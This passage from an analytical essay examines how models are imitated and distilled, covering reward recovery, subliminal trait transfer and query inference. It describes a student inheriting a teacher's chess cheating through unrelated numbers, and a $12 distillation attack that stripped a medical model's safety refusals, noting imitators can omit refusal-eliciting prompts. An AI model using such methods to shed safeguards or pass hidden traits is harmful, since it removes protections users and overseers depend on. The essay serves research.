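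In several experiments, the base model could already produce the solutions that it seemed to learn through reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, and solved every one when given 64 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base models could already produce the reasoning of the models trained from them, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the problems that a model never solves during training, which give it no successful attempt to learn from.

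A developer can get around this by choosing the tasks and their order carefully. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them, which is hard to describe as better presentation of an existing skill.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a convincing explanation for the disagreement. The team trained small base models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each base had seen. These problems had 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, because the bases could already solve them. But when the team used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which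 the bases could occasionally solve, the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20.

The same team tested whether a skill would carry over to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed when the setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the base's training text, but worked once it made up 1 per cent. These models had only 100 million weights, so the thresholds may not hold for commercial models. Still, the result suggests that a specialisation can include new abilities if its developer has found tasks just beyond what the base can do. An imitator may acquire such an ability more easily than the developer did, because the teacher's answers supply successful attempts that the base could not produce by itself.

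Facts are a clearer exception to the hypothesis. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes six models that answered only 4 to 6 per cent of questions about a set of facts before fine-tuning, so nearly everything they could answer afterwards came from the new material. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote facts about Python code libraries into a small model's weights. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.7 points on seven libraries that the model had learned little about, but hardly changed on an eighth, which it seems to have learned already. On one library, accuracy rose by 12.5 points from only 18 facts.

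According to research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models learn new facts slowly, may start inventing other facts as a side effect, and often can't apply what they learned in reverse. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" may not be able to answer a question about B. One answer may therefore not show an imitator everything that follows from a fact, and a student model trained on that answer may not be able to work out the rest.

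### Recovering the raters' scores

So far it has been enough for the imitator to have some good base model. An imitator who has exactly the same base as the teacher can also compare the two and estimate what the raters rewarded. In the earlier example, training on a law firm's ratings raised the probability of A, the careful answer, from 0.20 to 0.65 and lowered that of B, the friendly one, from 0.50 to 0.22. Turning the reward formula round gives

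r(A) − r(B) = β · [ln(0.65/0.20) − ln(0.22/0.50)] ≈ 2β

With β = 1, the result is 2, which is exactly how much higher the firm's raters scored A, so the imitator can work out this difference without seeing any ratings.

The outsider usually doesn't know β, so the calculation gives the differences between scores in unknown units. The scores are also known only up to a constant that can differ between questions, so an outsider can learn that raters preferred answer A to answer B, but not whether they liked the best answer to one question more than the best answer to another. The formula also assumes that the developer trained on ratings. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows how to recover a reward from a model trained only on example answers, so a developer who never collected ratings could be exposed too.

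A customer who sees only text has to estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. If the customer knows the base's probabilities exactly and collects n answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly

β · √[1/(n · p(A)) + 1/(n · p(B))]

where p(A) and p(B) are the teacher's probabilities. In the law firm's case, with β = 1, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.25, so the estimate would usually fall between 1.5 and 2.5. With 10,000 answers the error drops to 0.025. Rare answers are much harder to score. If the teacher gave B only once in 10,000 times, the customer would need about 160,000 answers to get the error back down to 0.25.

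Real answers are also too long to count in this way, since a model will hardly ever write the same legal memo twice. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer to each question from among several by its base model. To do this, the network has to give high scores to whatever distinguishes the fine-tuned model's answers, and the unknown constants cancel. Its scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the rewards the developers had used. When the team trained new models on these scores, judges preferred the new models to the originals about half the time.

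This comes close to copying the effect of a company's ratings without access to them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so the network may not recover the raters' real reasons, but this matters little to an imitator who only wants the behaviour. The team was trying to detect flawed rewards, such as one that favours long answers, and an imitator could use the same method to find a flaw and leave it out of the copy.

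### Subliminal learning

When two models share a base, one can also pass a trait to the other through text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base, the student, on the rest. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the word "owl".

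The strength of the effect depends strongly on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights, and concluded that low-rank adapters caused it. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. With far more sequences, training all the weights also transmitted the preference, so adapters seem to strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

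Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can be fragile. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a standard introduction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same introduction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of its answers. When the introduction called it Qwen instead, it mentioned them in about 1 per cent.

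Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for part of the effect. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights, where d is small. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J·d, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce half the square of this difference, its first step points in the direction JᵀJ·d. Multiplying that step by d shows whether it leads toward the teacher:

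d · (JᵀJ·d) = |J·d|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. The result guarantees only the direction of a small step, so the transfer can still be tiny. If the student starts from other weights, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's comes from their different bases, and its step need not align with d.

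Experiments mostly support this. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues ran a finer test on small Pythia models. All the models in the table below share the same design and training text, but some pairs differ in their random starting weights or in the order in which they read the text. The gain is the rise in the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a control student.

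| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

A teacher and student don't need to share a base model for transfer to occur, but it is usually much weaker when they don't. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, same-model pairs no longer had a consistent advantage. Much of that transfer came through the probabilities of the animals' names, which a customer who receives only numbers would not see.

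Practical skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. When they trained a student with the same base on those answers, its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the teacher scored 95.2 per cent. Nvidia's Nemotron, which has a different base, scored 9.5 per cent after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training brought it to 80.9 per cent.

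Qwen could already count letters a little. When Dubiński and colleagues tried a skill that was entirely new to the base, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, the student learned none of it from unrelated text alone, and only part of it when they added the teacher's probabilities. This makes subliminal learning a poor way to steal a valuable skill. It is more of a problem for an imitator who wants only some of what the teacher has. In another experiment, they trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess, along with the teacher's probabilities. The student then tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model.

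### The same base and a comparable base

Two developers have the *same* base if they start from identical weights. They have *comparable* bases if their models are about equally capable, even if different companies trained them on different text. Yudkowsky's first premise requires only a comparable base. Alpaca had at most a comparable base, since it was built on Meta's LLaMA and text-davinci-003 was not, but it still picked up much of its teacher's manner. A capable student can learn from an answer's content whichever base produced it.

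Recovering the raters' scores depends much more on having the right base. Suppose an imitator's own base gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.40, instead of the true 0.20 and 0.50. With β = 1, the calculation now gives

ln(0.65/0.30) − ln(0.22/0.40) ≈ 1.4

The correct answer is 2. Collecting more answers from the teacher would not help, because the error comes entirely from the difference between the bases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) considers an extreme case, treating the difference between a Google model and a Meta model as a reward that would turn one into the other. An imitator whose base is only similar to the teacher's would recover a mixture of such differences and the raters' preferences, and would have trouble separating them.

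An imitator can get the same base model for some products but not others. A competitor of Harvey's could download Kimi K3, compare its answers with Tenet's and try to work out what the lawyers' rubrics rewarded. Someone copying a closed model usually can't get the weights it started from, so they have to learn from the content of its answers.

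## Learning from another model's answers: what is copied and what is not

To learn from the content of a teacher's answers, an imitator follows the procedure that produced Alpaca. It chooses questions q₁, …, qₙ, collects the teacher's answers y₁, …, yₙ, and trains a student to minimise

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p_student(yᵢ | qᵢ)

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answers in place of an expert's. It covers only the questions the imitator asked. The student's answers to other questions depend on how well it generalises, and most of the disagreement about imitation is over how well it does.

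### Answers, probabilities, weights and training data

An imitator sees only the tokens that the teacher happened to choose and not its full probabilities, but imitation is closer to textbook distillation than this suggests. If the answers are random draws from the teacher's probabilities, the average loss on any question is

H(p_teacher) + KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. KL, the divergence used in the penalty for leaving the base, is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. With unlimited answers to each question, imitation would therefore have the same target as textbook distillation.

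In practice, an imitator usually has only a few answers to each question, and often just one. Suppose a teacher model that drafts leases writes "the tenant must" 70 per cent of the time and "the tenant shall" 30 per cent. Textbook distillation gives the student both probabilities, whereas an imitator with 100 answers can only estimate them, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. If the API always returns the most probable word, the imitator can't recover the 30 per cent from any number of answers, and the student will learn to write "must" every time.

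In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied when distillation is worth the computing it takes, and found that it can outperform ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students. An imitator always has an existing teacher, which another company has paid for, but must learn without the teacher's output probabilities.

Companies also use the word "distillation" for a way of merging their own models. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* separates *off-policy* training, such as imitation, in which a student learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere, from *on-policy* training, in which the student writes its own attempts and receives a score for them. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading developers now train a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or code, and merge the experts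 into one model by having them grade every token that the student writes. The experts are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base. An outsider can't grade every token through an ordinary API, because doing so requires the teacher's probabilities. A developer that reports using distillation may well mean this internal procedure rather than copying from a competitor.

Imitation doesn't recover the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, and it can give similar answers even if its internal design is quite different. The student also doesn't get the private examples used to train the teacher, although the teacher may occasionally repeat one in an answer.

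### Capability and fidelity

When people say that a student has copied its teacher, they may mean that it has the same *capability*, which is how well it does the task, or that it has high *fidelity*, which is how closely its answers match the teacher's.

Suppose a teacher model judges whether each of ten contract clauses is enforceable, and gets six right. A student model that gets all ten right has a capability of 100 per cent, but its fidelity is only 60 per cent because it agrees with the teacher on six clauses, barely more than the five expected from tossing a coin. Another student that repeats all ten of the teacher's verdicts, including the mistakes, has a fidelity of 100 per cent and a capability of 60 per cent.

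Accurate models agree to some extent even without copying. If the teacher answers a fraction *a* of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student a fraction *s*, they must agree on at least *a* + *s* − 1 of the questions. So two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree at least 80 per cent of the time, even if neither was trained on the other's answers. A fidelity score is therefore of little use unless it is compared with the agreement between two models trained separately.

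A competitor that wants to win customers will mostly care about capability. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the teacher or find inputs that make it fail.

### Early copies of commercial services

Researchers were copying language services several years before Alpaca. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues copied specialised versions of BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Some answered questions about a passage, and others judged whether one sentence follows from another. Because BERT was public, an imitator could start from the same kind of base as the service. Wallace, Stern and Song extended this work to commercial translation in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), and reported that a student model could learn something even when the questions were random gibberish.

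Wallace and his colleagues sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a student model on each service's German translations. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translator's version. Bing scored 32.9 and its student 32.4. Google scored 32.0 and its student 31.5, while the gap for Systran was 0.2. From Nepali to English, Google scored 22.1 and its student 22.0, compared with 15.1 for the best public system. The team estimated that the data for an English-to-German student model could cost as little as $10.

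The researchers also tested whether the student needs to know how the teacher works. In trials with teachers they had trained themselves, students with a different internal design from the teacher's did almost as well as students with the same design. Questions drawn from a different kind of text than the teacher had trained on slowed the learning but did not prevent it. When the student used the same source sentences as the teacher, it learned faster from the teacher's translations than the teacher had learned from human ones, probably because machine translations are simpler and more regular.

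The team measured fidelity by scoring each student's translations against its teacher's instead of a human's. Two models with the same design and data but different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. The students scored between 63 and about 70 against their teachers, so they had learned some of the teachers' particular choices as well as how to translate.

Translation is well suited to imitation because every answer shows the full skill and any English sentence can serve as a question. Developers at the time also trained many translation systems from scratch, so their main secret was the training data. A chatbot such as ChatGPT also has a private base model, and its owner had spent far more on that model than an imitator could afford.

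### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known challenge to the optimism that followed Alpaca. The team trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Instead of paying for answers, they collected conversations that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

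The team was surprised by how well the students did at first. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers judged about 70 per cent of the best students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the team added more imitation data, and on automatic tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the students did no better than their own base models and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model steadily improved the results.

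The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. The table compares their answers with ChatGPT's on several points of style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely the students could match it.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
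| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, the team asked the student how one machine-learning method improves on another. Its answer had an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, much like ChatGPT's, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker with no training in the field would have had trouble noticing the errors. The team had also left programming questions out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. This probably favoured the students, since a confident tone helps least on programming questions.

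Gudibande and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between the base models. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and a set of answers roughly a thousand times smaller than a base model's training text could hardly make up for that. They concluded that anyone who wants a better open model should improve the base model.

*Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes students that got worse at some tasks after training on answers from a Llama model. A little further training on generic chat responses that a student had written before this training usually restored its old performance quickly, although those responses were unrelated to the tasks. Beginning an answer with some of the student's own earlier text also helped. The students seem to have kept their old skills, but the Llama model's style interfered with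 them. A similar effect may explain part of the decline in the students of 2023, but it wouldn't explain why they failed to gain any of ChatGPT's knowledge.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't test Yudkowsky's first premise, which assumes that the student's base is comparable to the teacher's. The students in its experiments had much weaker bases than their teacher, ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that when two groups have equally good bases, one can easily mimic the other's persona and behaviour without paying people to annotate data. They expect companies that add private fine-tuning data to an off-the-shelf model to be more vulnerable to such copying. This is a sensible extrapolation, but they didn't test it.

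### Reasoning traces and skills within reach

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers, and published the trace along with the weights. It also released several smaller students, which were Qwen2.5 models trained on text from R1. DeepSeek owned R1, but an outside imitator would use the same method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the students' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for secondary-school students, on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

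| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion in use at a time | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to its teacher, in contrast to the flat benchmark scores of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that matching the students' GPQA results without a teacher would have taken several times as much computing in the first stage of training, and matching their MATH results orders of magnitude more. The base model still matters a good deal. The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's ability on MATH but little of it on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

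These are published scores that Epoch AI reanalysed, and they have several possible explanations. The Qwen bases were better than the LLaMA models of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 required about 4 billion tokens of text, 27 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. That text also contained the reasoning as well as the answers.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) isolates the effect of the teacher's reasoning. The researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights either on questions and final answers alone or on text that also included the reasoning. The teachers were small or mid-sized commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 0.8 per cent before this training, 3.4 per cent after training on final answers alone, and between 52 and 55 per cent, depending on the teacher,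 after training that included the reasoning.

On the harder MATH problems, the traces mattered much less. Bare answers raised the score from 1 to 11 per cent, and traces raised it to between 12 and 16. The very low starting scores suggest that the untrained model often failed to give answers in the expected format, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

Traces can have such a large effect because small improvements on each step compound. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If training raises the success rate on each step to 99 per cent, the model will solve about 90 per cent of such problems. A trace gives the student an example of every step, whereas a final answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong. The student has to be able to follow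 most of the steps already, though. If its success rate on each step rose from 10 to 19 per cent, it would still fail almost every time.

In January 2025, the NovaSky lab at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, a reasoning model that it had distilled for less than $450. Quanta Magazine reported that Sky-T1 performed similarly to a much larger open model. Training on such a small budget can't have added much new knowledge, so it presumably drew out and organised abilities that the base model already had.

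Better scores after training on a teacher's answers do not prove that the student copied anything. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open-weight model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it improved at financial reasoning. They also trained a version of the same model on its own answers, and it reached the same score. All three work for CTGT, which markets AI to financial firms, and they might have preferred a result that made foreign teachers unnecessary. Still, every study of imitation ought to include this comparison, because without it a gain from practice in the field looks like a gain from the teacher.

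The form of a trace also affects how well the student learns from it. *TraceForge* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the questions and answers fixed and changed only the reasoning between them. Traces written in the style of the student's own model family beat the teacher's by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert writes that developers of open reasoning models have had a hard time switching to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

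Lambert, who writes about training open models, thinks imitation is becoming less important overall. It works best early in fine-tuning, when a developer wants to move a model into a new field and can use perhaps a million prompts with good answers to establish a way of reasoning. The developer then has to filter more examples and run long stages of reinforcement learning, which now account for more of the final performance. Lambert adds that the answers would be very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning.

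Epoch AI reaches a similar view by considering how much computing a developer needs. It guesses that training on a leading model's output can reduce this severalfold for a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold, and by more for narrow ones. It calls the evidence patchy. In one of its examples, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch treats as a distilled version, in only about 56 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. But such smaller models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling many facts.

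### Facts the base did not have

At first sight, Gudibande and colleagues seem to have copied facts fairly well when they targeted a single task. They gave ChatGPT ten sample questions from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and had it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table gives the students' scores on Natural Questions itself.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
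|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31. The 13-billion-weight student made up 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT, and the smaller student made up 5 of 14. The team takes this as evidence that copying one behaviour is much more feasible than copying all of a model's behaviours.

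The gain is weaker evidence that facts passed from one model to the other. The 6,000 questions were meant to resemble the test questions without repeating them, and knowing who sang one song doesn't help with who sang another. Most of the gain probably came from facts that LLaMA had already learned in its first stage of training but did not reliably produce. The test also counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected wording, which favours a student trained on answers of a few words over one trained on chatty conversations. The larger base model may have done better simply because it had already learned more facts.

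Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as training a model to extract its own knowledge, much as in the superficial alignment hypothesis. They warn that a student may learn to guess confidently if its training answers contain facts that its base model hasn't learned. This could explain mistakes such as Alpaca naming the wrong capital for Tanzania, although nobody has shown that imitation caused that error.

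When facts are independent of one another, an imitator has to obtain each of them. Take the law firm from the previous section, with 100,000 confidential cases that each had 16 equally likely outcomes. Suppose an imitator collects the outcomes of 10,000 cases and its student remembers all of them. The student can still only guess at the other 90,000, so it will be right on

0.10 + 0.90 × 1/16 ≈ 0.16

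or 16 per cent of all the cases. A better base wouldn't raise this figure, since the outcomes appear nowhere in public. More answers would, at a steady rate, until the imitator had asked about everything. Style behaves quite differently. In the comparison with ChatGPT, the students already sounded as authoritative as the teacher after 20 million tokens, and the next 130 million made no difference to that.

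Many professional specialisations fall between these extremes. A model that reviews mergers uses general legal reasoning that a good base model has largely learned, conventions that might be evident from a few hundred documents, and perhaps some details about particular clients. An imitator could copy the conventions quickly, but it would not pick up details about a client who was never mentioned in the questions or answers.

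### Safeguards

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and to add warnings where needed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models learned some of this behaviour from ChatGPT. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the students produced less of it as the amount of imitation data grew, because they had learned to decline much as ChatGPT does. The imitation data included conversations that people had posted online, and ChatGPT refused requests in some of them.

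An imitator who asks only harmless questions may not copy the teacher's refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) put 48,000 medical questions from public collections to Meditron-7B, a specialised medical model, and used 25,000 of the answers to train a LLaMA-3 student with a small low-rank adapter. The attack cost about $12. When each model was given 50 harmful medical requests, the teacher failed to refuse 14 per cent of them, the untouched base 78 per cent and the student 94 per cent.

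The loss function explains most of this. The training pairs were ordinary questions and answers, so the student was never rewarded for refusing. The base model already complied with most of the harmful requests, so the student started without the teacher's tendency to refuse, and training on medical answers seems to have made it even more willing to comply. On a larger set of about 5,000 generated requests, an automatic classifier judged 65 per cent of the student's answers unsafe, compared with 49 per cent of the teacher's and 48 per cent of the base model's.

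Jahan and Sun go too far when they describe the student as a faithful copy in other respects. On one measure of similarity in meaning, its answers to harmless questions scored 0.42 against the teacher's, below the 0.50 scored by the base model without fine-tuning. On another measure, the student scored slightly higher than the base, at 0.35 to 0.32. These figures do not show that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill. The safety figures are also inconsistent. The classifier flagged 66 per cent of the teacher's answers to the 50 requests as unsafe, although the teacher had supposedly refused 86 per cent of them, so the refusal count or the classifier must be unreliable to some degree. However, the student scored worst on every safety measure, so the direction of the result is probably right even if its size is not.

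Training on another model's answers can also leave behind restrictions that the imitator doesn't want. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher in the financial study, scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other subjects. The students that Yu and colleagues trained on its answers showed no such gap and stayed at the level of the original American model. The teacher and students had different bases, so this result is consistent with the finding that unrelated text transmits hidden traits mainly between models with the same base. An imitator who starts from the teacher's own base can be less confident that unwanted traits won't be copied.

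If a copy is built on a different base model from the teacher's, whether it learns the teacher's safeguards depends largely on which questions its developers ask. Developers who want the safeguards can include requests the teacher will refuse, while others can leave those requests out or delete the refusals before training.

### The third premise

Yudkowsky's third premise, that a model's specialisation can be learned from its answers, holds up well for the model's manner, which a student model picks up almost completely from a moderate amount of text. It also holds for many skills that the student's base model nearly has, especially when the student can see the reasoning behind the answers. For private facts, it holds only if the student has about as many answers as there are facts to copy, which amounts to collecting the private data.

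None of the experiments tests the case he cared about most, in which an imitator starts from an equally good base and tries to copy the advantage a commercial product gained from expensive private specialisation. The experiments on translation services come closest, and there the students nearly matched their teachers, but a translated sentence shows far more of the skill behind it than a legal memo does. A model such as Harvey's Tenet has to search a client's files and decide what matters. The finished memo contains the conclusions and perhaps some of the argument, but omits most of the searching and discarded drafts. For similar reasons, Epoch AI doubts that imitation can replace a model's own trial and error across a wide range of working environments.

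The premise is therefore right about the parts of a specialisation that the answers display, but too strong as a claim about the whole. The answers display nearly all of what is valuable in a model prized for how it writes or for the reasoning it shows. But if a model draws on a large private archive, an imitator could train on a million of its answers and still lack most of what customers pay for, because the questions didn't cover that material.

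## Working out which questions to ask

A model's specialisation shows in only a few of the answers it could give. Harvey's Tenet will probably answer a request for a bread recipe much as Kimi K3 would. Its legal training matters when the question is about something like a merger agreement with an odd indemnity clause. A competitor can't see Harvey's private training set, so it has to guess which questions will bring out the specialisation. This is called *query inference*.

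Published experiments can make copying a model look easy, because the researchers often start with suitable questions, such as English sentences for a translation service. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a study of copying machine-learning models in general, argues that most of the reported success comes from data the copier already held, and that the literature therefore drastically overestimates the threat. It recommends testing what copiers can do with almost no suitable data.

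### How many questions it takes

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of the questions an imitator asks. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A behaviour that appears in response to 1 in 1,000 questions takes about 3,000 questions to find. If the imitator knows the field well enough to raise the rate to 1 in 20, finding it takes 59 questions. One example may not be enough to teach a student the behaviour, so the table also gives the number of questions needed to produce 100 examples on average.

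| How often the behaviour appears | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Questions for 100 examples on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 100 million |

A specialisation usually consists of many behaviours, but looking for all of them adds fewer questions than one might expect. If there are 100 behaviours, each appearing in 1 of 1,000 questions, about 7,600 questions give a 95 per cent chance of seeing every one at least once.

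Asking this many short questions is affordable. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) puts the price of 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at $70.13, so 3,000 would cost about $21. Knowing the field hardly matters at that price. It matters more when each question comes with a folder of documents and the teacher works on it for an hour. If such a task cost $10 (an invented figure), the imitator would pay $30,000 to find the behaviour by asking broadly, but $590 with good knowledge of the field. Asking broadly would also mean writing 3,000 convincing folders.

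### Public text and product documentation

The easiest source of questions is existing text. Wallace and his colleagues taught a student model something about translation using only random words, but random words contain nothing for a contract-reviewing model to review.

Public examples of the specialised task are a better source of questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, used such examples to copy the programming skills of OpenAI's models. They took the body of each question from public datasets and put a short instruction in front of it, such as a request to summarise the code in one sentence. A company has to tell customers what its product can do, so its documentation gives a competitor a list of instructions to try.

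The students, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, are far smaller than the teachers, but they scored 10.33 per cent higher on average on the tasks they had copied. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used a set of rules to filter out bad answers before training.

The choice between a plain question, a question with worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning also changed the results, by 5 to 63 per cent depending on the task. Worked examples generally helped, and the team recommends including three. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a noticeable difference only when the task was to write new code.

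### Questions written by a model

Public datasets may not cover what the imitator needs, and writing questions by hand is slow. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write them. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list. They kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already collected. This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

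One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Training on the examples still raised GPT-3's score on a set of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations. Because GPT-3 was learning from its own answers, the gain must have come from abilities it already had. Alpaca used the same method with a stronger model supplying the answers.

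Wang and colleagues also noticed that a model asked for test cases tends to write ordinary ones. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly produced sentences without any. The team therefore chose the label first and then asked for a sentence to fit it. Someone copying a contract-review model could likewise ask for clauses that are probably unenforceable, rather than rely on them appearing by chance.

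Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, generated questions without the 175 starting tasks. A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, in which special markers show whose turn it is. The user's question normally follows the marker that opens the user's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only that marker. Since a language model continues whatever text it receives, the models wrote a question that a user might ask. The team then gave each question to the same model to get an answer.

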